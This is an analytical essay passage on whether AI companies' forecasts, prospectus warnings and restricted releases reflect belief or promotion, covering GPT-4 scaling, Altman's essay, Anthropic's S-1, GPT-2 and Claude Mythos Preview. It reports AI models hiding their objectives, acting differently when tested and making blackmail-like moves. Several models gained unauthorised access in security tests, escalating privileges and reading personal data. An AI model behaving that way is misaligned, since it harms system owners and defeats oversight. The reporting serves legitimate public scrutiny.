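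The other forecast was of something customers pay for. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, approximately,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where the left side is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a set of problems *P*, *C* is compute, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. The left side shrinks towards zero as models improve. If it falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the typical pass rate rises from 37% to 61%. OpenAI fitted this curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training finished.

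The predictions were accurate for the problems they covered. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems because forecasters can't extrapolate from models that never solve them, though a new ability would show up on those same problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and published the graph for the third-easiest. It wrote that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

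OpenAI used a test called hindsight neglect to show that some abilities are hard to predict. A model reads about a bet and its result, and must judge whether the bet was a good idea. If someone pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 and loses, the bet was still wise. The test's worked examples are misleading because in all of them the good bets win and the bad ones lose. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it reversed the trend. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), most of the models tested got nearly every question right.

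This is real evidence that a lab can predict loss, and some abilities, from experiments that use little compute. But outsiders couldn't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret, citing competition and safety. It also published the forecasts only along with the results, so readers have to trust that it didn't leave out worse ones, though the misses it admitted count in its favour. Neither forecast concerned a dangerous ability, although OpenAI wrote that predicting capabilities matters for safety and that it hoped to register more predictions in advance.

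### Altman's promise of predictable gains

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much broader claim in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that it appeared one could spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains". Seven weeks later OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion.

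Altman based this on scaling laws, which he called accurate over many orders of magnitude. They are that accurate for loss, but he applied them to intelligence, which has no agreed unit of measurement. The GPT-4 report had treated loss and abilities separately.

Even if the logarithm is right, it is an odd thing to show an investor. Write

$$I = k \log_{10} R$$

with *I* for intelligence, *R* for resources and *k* a constant. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of intelligence. Starting from an arbitrary $100 million:

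| Total spending | Equal steps of intelligence gained | Cost of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | |
| $1 billion | 1 | $900 million |
| $10 billion | 2 | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | 3 | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | 4 | $900 billion |

Each step costs ten times as much as the one before, so if every step were worth the same amount, investors should have stopped long ago. The earlier argument that scaling laws "de-risk" training also fails to show that training is a good investment, since a predictable return can still be a bad one.

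Altman's third observation is supposed to fill the gap. He wrote that the socioeconomic value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Suppose each step takes ten times the spending and multiplies value by *g*. If *g* is 10, value keeps pace with spending. If *g* is 5, then after three steps spending has grown a thousandfold and value only 125-fold, even though value is growing exponentially. "Super-exponential" means that *g* itself keeps rising, so it eventually passes 10 and larger investments return more per dollar than smaller ones. The case for investing depends on *g*, which the essay does not estimate.

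Altman's second observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, makes the case for investing harder to assess. If training costs fall at anything like that rate, an investor who waits a year can buy the next step in capability for about what the last one cost. Spending now buys a lead over rivals that quickly loses value. Altman's supporting example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But OpenAI's price lists show a sixfold fall, from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch to $5 for GPT-4o. A 150-fold fall fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

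OpenAI has published no accounts that could be used to test the claim about value. Anthropic has, and *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives the relevant figures. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure, as a share of revenue | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% | $0.4 billion |
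| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% | $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

Between 2023 and 2025 the cost rose about 17-fold and revenue about 112-fold. At that rate, ten times the spending brings roughly 46 times the revenue, far above the break-even factor of ten. The first serious accounts available to test Altman's claim, which came from a competitor, therefore support it. But the test is rough because revenue was growing from almost nothing, new products and a larger sales force contributed as well as better models, and revenue measures only what customers pay, which may be more or less than what society gains.

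*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17.0 billion, while a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss. Without $2.0 billion in accounting charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is a weak argument against Altman. A better argument is that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Those contracts pay off only if *g* stays high at a scale nobody has tried.

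Altman also compared AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that, he wrote, people don't think much about transistor companies. That is a strange comparison for a chief executive to offer potential investors, since it implies that AI companies may not collect much of the value. It suggests he believed what he wrote, or at least that the essay was not written purely to attract investors.

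### The two messages in Anthropic's prospectus

Unlike an essayist, a company can't freely choose what to leave out of a prospectus, the document it must give to people who buy newly issued shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, became public on 26 October, ahead of the company's first sale of shares to the public. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) announced final terms of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all. About $79 billion of that went to Anthropic, before the banks' fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders.

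According to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026), Amazon and Google stood to own more than a quarter of Anthropic between them, and Anthropic had promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion. Google therefore gains as both an owner and a supplier if investors believe that more computing power reliably brings better models.

Anthropic describes the gains from AI to investors in sweeping terms. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the founders' letter to shareholders, in which they write that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself". The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that a draft Reuters saw in September ranked AI with electricity and industrialisation. Dina reports that Dario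 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was pitching an "age of miracles" during the sale.

In the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a less dramatic passage that matters more for predictability. Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It adds that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how far they pursue the goals their developers intend, "may decline as a result". The September draft included a related admission that a model which may know it is being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

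Side by side, the two messages look like this:

| Subject | The case for buying | The warning |
|---|---|---|
| New models | A continuous run of releases keeps Anthropic at the frontier and brings in revenue | Models sometimes develop unexpected abilities that may go unnoticed until after release |
| AI that does AI research | Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it | Progress could outrun Anthropic's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models |
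| How models behave | Anthropic builds reliable and trustworthy systems | Models may hide their objectives, and measuring alignment may get harder |
| Spending on safety | The market will reward it | The returns are unclear |
| Computing power | Commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars | Anthropic has underestimated its needs before, and may overestimate them next time |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan. A week after the first filing, Anthropic strengthened its warning about this in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Rijo, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would bring extra safety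 rules into force.

A reader could take that sentence as a boast. It also commits Anthropic to more work if it proves true, and leaving it out would have been risky if the company's internal estimates already supported it. Anthropic hasn't published those estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the word "imminently" out of caution or excitement.

### How long the warnings are

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares word counts from several technology companies' filings and shows that Anthropic's risk section was unusually long.

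| Company | Words on risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers | 50,400 |
| Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012 | 15,600 |

By Ortutay's count, the section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI. In the September draft, Anthropic gave roughly 80 pages to risk and 48 to describing its business.

These numbers are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Quantinuum wrote more than three times as much as Meta, though no one expects its technology to cause human extinction. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters, such as keeping key staff, depending on a few large customers, and a legal fight with the Pentagon. Huxiu counts nine risk factors on safety, six of which concern AI itself, and the extinction warning is a small part of a very long document.

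### What securities law rewards

Anthropic had to publish risk factors because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must add a summary if the discussion runs past 15 pages, and Anthropic's discussion was six times that long.

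Omitting a risk from a registration statement can cost a company far more than the few hours of a lawyer's time needed to add a warning. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. They can recover up to the amount their shares have fallen below the offering price, so if an undisclosed danger came to light and halved the price of Anthropic's shares, the claims could reach about $40 billion.

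US securities law protects a company's warnings much more than its optimistic forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 usually shields a publicly traded company's forward-looking statements if meaningful warnings accompany them. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour, but courts may still dismiss a complaint about a failed forecast if specific warnings accompanied it, under an older doctrine known as "bespeaks caution". Warnings therefore protect a company both by disclosing risks and by helping to shield its optimistic statements.

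The resulting incentives favour warnings over promises. Shareholders may sue if Anthropic promises excellent models and the models disappoint, but they lose no money from a warning of catastrophe that proves wrong. Lawyers would be negligent if they didn't lean towards warning. Amodei had also left them little choice, because he has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes, and a plaintiff would certainly have quoted that figure against a prospectus that ignored the subject. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already discussed in September how the lawyers might word the warning.

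The State of AI, an online publication, argues that a warning in a prospectus is more credible than one in a speech because the company is legally liable for what the prospectus says. That reasoning holds for reassuring statements, because the company will pay if they turn out to be false, but liability adds very little credibility to warnings, since hardly anyone gets sued for warning too much.

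Legal liability does make specific facts more credible. A federal appeals court allowed shareholder lawsuits against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 over risk factors that described events as merely possible when they had allegedly already happened. That gives a company reason to report real incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These statements are better evidence than claims about what AI "could" do, because an investigator could check them and a false one would be costly.

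Law alone can't explain how much Anthropic wrote about risk. SpaceX, which owns a frontier lab, faced the same rules but wrote less than half as many pages on the subject. Some of the difference is because AI is only part of SpaceX's business, but Anthropic's long record of public warnings probably accounts for more. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated purpose, which is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders who have read about existential risk in the prospectus will find it harder to object later if the directors give up revenue for safety.

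### Enforcement against exaggerated AI claims

American regulators pursue companies that exaggerate to investors about AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely advertised that it fed clients' data into an AI that picked investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when people were stepping in on the great majority of orders. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases that he attributed to AI.

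All these cases concern what a product was doing when the company made the claim, which an investigator can establish from records. None concerns a forecast about future models or an exaggerated danger. Altman's claim of "super-exponential" value would be very hard to prosecute, because nobody could show that it was false when he wrote it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion. Companies have the most freedom in how they frame claims about AI's distant future, whether hopeful or frightening.

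### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger or played it down

Some readers will see the extinction warning as promotion, reasoning that a product powerful enough to end civilisation must be worth owning. Ortutay comes close to this view, writing that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The share sale gives the theory some support, since the warnings had been public for three weeks when Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a price above its range, at a time when investors were nervous about AI shares. But investors who ignored the warnings, or had heard them before, would have behaved the same way.

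Mowshowitz thinks the opposite, that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as routine. He also says it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company while claiming a great mission. He has an interest of his own, since his readers come to him partly for his alarm about AI, but he supports the charge with a close reading that anyone can check against the filing.

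The published quotations mostly support him. "Could pose" might mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million, and an investor would want to know which. Anthropic acknowledges to investors that the concern exists even "within our organization", but its leaders and staff have given stronger warnings in public. Its chief executive has put the risk at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has estimated the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet.

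The milder wording in the document that sold the shares counts against Anthropic on the first of the four tests, whether a speaker tells different audiences different things. The wording has an innocent explanation, because lawyers prefer statements that a company can defend to one man's guess at a probability. But it also conflicts with the usual suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates danger to sell shares, since the exaggeration should then have been greatest in that document.

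Mowshowitz goes too far if he means that Anthropic hid the technical problems. It disclosed that its models may conceal their objectives and that their behaviour has sometimes resembled blackmail, which a company trying to sound normal would be unlikely to volunteer. Anthropic was less open about its response. It told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" but, according to the Reuters report, did not say how much it spends. In early September it had said that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July. That is a real commitment, but a small one given the danger Amodei describes, and investors would have learned more from a full year's figures than from a longer list of risks.

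Readers can use the prospectus to check whether Anthropic's optimism is consistent with its warnings, but not to determine whether the danger itself is overstated.

Anthropic's financial case and its warnings are largely compatible because they concern different things. The financial case depends on models improving overall and on customers paying for the improvement, while the warnings mostly concern particular abilities, behaviour and harm.

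The gain and the danger are harder to separate in this way when AI does AI research, because both have the same cause. Faster research would give Anthropic better products and could also leave it with models it can't evaluate in time. Anthropic can say both without contradicting itself, but the danger grows as the plan succeeds, so investors can't fund the gain without also funding the danger.

The messages do conflict over how models behave in use. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and expects the market to reward trustworthy systems. Customers can't test for hidden objectives themselves, so they rely on Anthropic's measurements, which Anthropic warns may get worse. Both statements concern the same models and the same kind of predictability, so they are compatible only if other safeguards make up for weaker measurement, or if customers care about everyday reliability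 and not about rare deception. Investors have good reason to ask Anthropic which it is counting on.

### No OpenAI filing to compare

OpenAI's investors can't yet make the same comparison. The company filed its IPO paperwork confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that OpenAI then postponed the sale, probably until 2027. The SEC lets a company keep its draft private until 15 days before it starts pitching to investors. Anthropic made its filing public on the last day allowed, so OpenAI's may not appear until shortly before its shares go on sale.

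Until then, the public record of what OpenAI tells investors consists largely of essays, interviews and announcements. Fraud laws apply to these too, but no rule requires Altman to list the reasons gains might not happen when he writes that they are predictable.

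## Announcing that a model is dangerous, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A warning in a prospectus costs a company very little. Announcing that a finished model is too dangerous to release should cost more, because the company gives up some of what it could have earned by selling the model. OpenAI made such an announcement about GPT-2 in February 2019, as did Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics called both announcements publicity stunts. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

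### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a text generator, on 8 million web pages and built it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Given an opening sentence, it could write several coherent paragraphs, but even on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI released only the smallest version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full model's size, and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code.

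OpenAI was more careful in its announcement of GPT-2 than in its publicity. In the announcement, it called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance, and Matt Gardner, a researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. News outlets then ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they didn't know GPT-2 was dangerous but weren't sure it was safe. The Next Web concluded that the company had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

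Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time while outside partners studied them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

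OpenAI cited the small gain at the last step as a reason to release the full model. By August, it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size copy, but a capable attacker could probably have built one.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI and its partners monitored online forums and found some people discussing misuse of GPT-2. These people showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted it. If so, OpenAI's warning had drawn these people's attention to the possibility of misuse. The fear had some basis, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone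 had misused the model, and acknowledged that skilled groups such as state agencies would be hard to observe.

OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it lost no sales by waiting to release the full model, and it gained mainly attention. It may also have gained recruits, since the announcement invited people to apply. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The headlines may have helped attract that investment, but Microsoft could judge the research for itself.

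OpenAI later changed its account of the GPT-2 release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that the company came to describe the release as a case of "outsized caution", which it attributed to an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the assumption had played no part and that releasing GPT-2 in stages was exactly what OpenAI now recommended. By then OpenAI had products to release and benefited from making caution look outdated. The change in its account counts against OpenAI on the second test, which is whether a claim changes when the commercial incentive does, although the company had also had six more years to learn how people use language models.

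Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, told Nolan that the 2025 account felt like "marketing" and was "a way to hype AGI". So critics called OpenAI's caution a publicity stunt in 2019 and its retreat from that caution marketing in 2025. Either accusation could be right. But if everything a company says is marketing, calling it marketing doesn't help anyone decide which of its statements to believe.

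### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Anthropic made a much more specific claim in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April. It described a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest shareholders, were among the partners. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* later reported that Anthropic had invited about 150 more organisations.

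*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical case. In its tests, Anthropic's previous best model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do this, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the abilities "emerged" from general improvements in coding and reasoning. This is the weakest sense of "emergent" used in the argument over PaLM's Bengali, and here too outsiders can't check the claim without the training data.

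They couldn't check most of the flaws either, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the details of the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic partly solved this problem by publishing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and finding a different document with the same code is practically impossible. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can confirm that it already had that report in April. However, a hash can't show that there are thousands of serious flaws. For that, Anthropic relied on a sample of 198 reports, and its paid reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

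The British government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provided the first substantial outside evidence. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

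The institute then tested a newer version. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, it completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and succeeded in three of ten attacks on a simulated industrial control system, where the earlier version had failed. The Decoder also reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even that trend. Because the institute has no shares to sell, its errors are good evidence that this ability was hard to predict.

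GPT-5.5's results also suggest that Anthropic's lead was small. XBOW, which sells security testing, called Mythos Preview "a major advance", but found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

The model's attack on HAWK is even harder to dismiss as promotion. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, each of which doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts the steps needed to break it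 from about 2^128 to 2^64, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, although they had more reason than anyone to dispute the attack. Any competent cryptographer could also check the mathematics. The attack is therefore strong evidence that the model is powerful, but weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK and finding the weakness probably prevented harm. The attack also came nearly four months after Anthropic's warning, which had mostly concerned flaws in ordinary software.

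Anthropic gained more from its announcement than OpenAI had. It offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The Decoder put the model's price at about five times that of Anthropic's Opus models. A credit costs the seller less than its face value, and giving credits to large companies is an ordinary way to win customers. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The revenue it gave up by not selling the model to everyone is unknown, but would be small if few people would have paid that price.

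Some critics dismissed the restrictions as a PR move. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that an accidentally leaked draft of the announcement had already contained the warning, but a draft written for publication is weak evidence of what a company privately believes. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the model's skill at building attacks "one of our primary motivations" for the limited release, so there may have been others.

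Anthropic's warning was better founded than OpenAI's, largely because it described an ability that a government laboratory could test within weeks. OpenAI was guessing what strangers would do with fluent text, which depends on their motives as much as on the model. It is no clearer whether Anthropic's limited release prevented any attacks than whether OpenAI's did.

### The argument that warnings are a sales pitch

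By autumn 2026 critics were applying the charge to warnings of human extinction as well. Their argument has four steps:

1. A technology dangerous enough to fear must be powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for power.
3. AI companies know this.
4. Therefore the companies issue warnings in order to attract money.

In a Fortune commentary, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Boston College communication professor Michael Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than something able to cause extinction. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, writes that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress potential investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses the companies'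 warnings alongside their record fundraising.

The critics often call this "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), quotes Vinsel's definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". That definition covers a critic with nothing to sell who takes a company's boasts at face value and then condemns the results. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives the example of alarm about disinformation, which the journalist Joseph Bernstein argued supported Facebook's sales pitch, since a platform able to swing elections would also be a good place to advertise. By October 2026, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, was using the word for exaggerated self-criticism by the sellers. This newer meaning implies that a company spreads hype on purpose, whereas a critic can do so by mistake.

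The claim that danger implies power is true of only some dangers. It clearly holds for Mythos Preview, since the skill that lets a model attack software also lets it find flaws for the owner to fix. It fails for a model that hides its objectives or ignores instructions, because those are defects in a product. GPT-2's supposed danger required only a large supply of plausible text. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails, but the extinction warnings are mostly about future systems, not the ones customers can use today.

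Seymour disputes the first step for a different reason. He argues that a language model has no goals of its own, and that the warnings depend on mistaking patterns that researchers describe as goals for real causes of behaviour. If he is right, people who warn of a scheming superintelligence are exaggerating the technology's power. His objection doesn't affect the hacking results, though, because a model that takes over a simulated network has done so whether or not it had goals.

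Investors clearly pay for powerful AI, but it is less clear whether they pay more when a company also warns of catastrophe. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares with such a warning in its prospectus, but its revenue was also growing quickly, so the sale doesn't show whether the warning helped. The critics don't compare companies that warn with companies that don't. Serazio also describes AI as deeply unpopular and notes that the industry's bets pay off only if people adopt it, which suggests that frightening the public could be bad for business. Techdirt quotes the journalist Brian Merchant's reply that scaring off customers doesn't matter "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". That may be true of corporate buyers who fear falling behind, but the argument is less persuasive when the customer is a hospital or a school.

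AI companies know that dramatic claims attract attention. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 made headlines in 2019, and in 2022 Anthropic researchers listed advertising among the motives for building large models.

The critics' argument is weakest where it infers a motive from that knowledge. A dentist who warns a patient about gum disease knows the warning will bring in money, but usually gives it because the patient has gum disease. To show that a company warns for the sake of sales, critics would need evidence that it wouldn't have given the same warning without them, and none of these critics provides any. Such evidence could include internal messages, or alarm that faded whenever it stopped increasing sales.

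Two of the three don't claim it. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", and that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Seymour doesn't doubt that the employees who gave the latest warnings believe them. Only Marx's headline plainly assigns a motive, which is that the companies want to be believed so they can fill their pockets. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) scorns the predictions but thinks that many of the people who make them are sincere.

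*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) suggests another motive, arguing that AI companies' talk of future risks serves to fight regulation, as tobacco companies' calls for more research did. A company might give the same warning to impress investors or to distract regulators, which is another reason not to infer a motive from the warning alone.

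The critics have commercial incentives too. Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who argued that the threat of extinction is real, and invited readers to buy a subscription to read both. It could therefore profit from alarm and scepticism in the same week. That has no bearing on whether Marx or Soares is right, and the same standard has to apply to Anthropic's claims.

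### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Seymour, Serazio and Marx were answering warnings that began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at the two companies. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

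Coxon had given up money to say so. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if alarm makes AI companies more attractive, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness by name seems unlikely to have that effect. Mills doesn't say how many Anthropic shares he lost, so outsiders can't calculate how much he gave up, although the company's valuation was close to $1 trillion that summer.

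Coxon's resignation is better evidence about what AI researchers believe than about whether AI will kill anyone. He had worked beside them at two companies and could tell whether they talked about extinction when no customers were listening. But Ball notes that when CNN asked him how extinction might happen, he pointed to a well-publicised incident in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test. Citing it required no inside knowledge. Coxon also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that it would.

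Several people who stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon. Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another researcher there, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree". These people presumably own shares in Anthropic, so their warnings are weaker evidence than Coxon's. Hubinger's admission is an exception, because Anthropic markets itself as the careful company and he conceded that it has no plan for the central problem. A company that warned only for publicity would be less likely to let a senior researcher say so in public.

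People outside the companies also support the warnings, as do many of the companies' own employees. David Krueger, an academic, told Canadian members of parliament in testimony published on openparliament.ca that it is "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate stunt, because researchers were raising these concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and has left Google, also warns of extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Academics and retired researchers have reputations to protect, but they don't earn more when Anthropic's share price rises.

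Krueger's point about history shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't explain why a chief executive repeats it during a fundraising year. Even if the staff are sincere, commercial motives could still play a part, because a company that mostly hires people who already think AI will transform the world has no need to ask them to exaggerate. Seymour describes how such a belief can be sincere and still serve the business. People who think the technology is coming anyway and could kill everyone can conclude that conscientious people ought to build it before reckless ones do, which also justifies raising unlimited capital.

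### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

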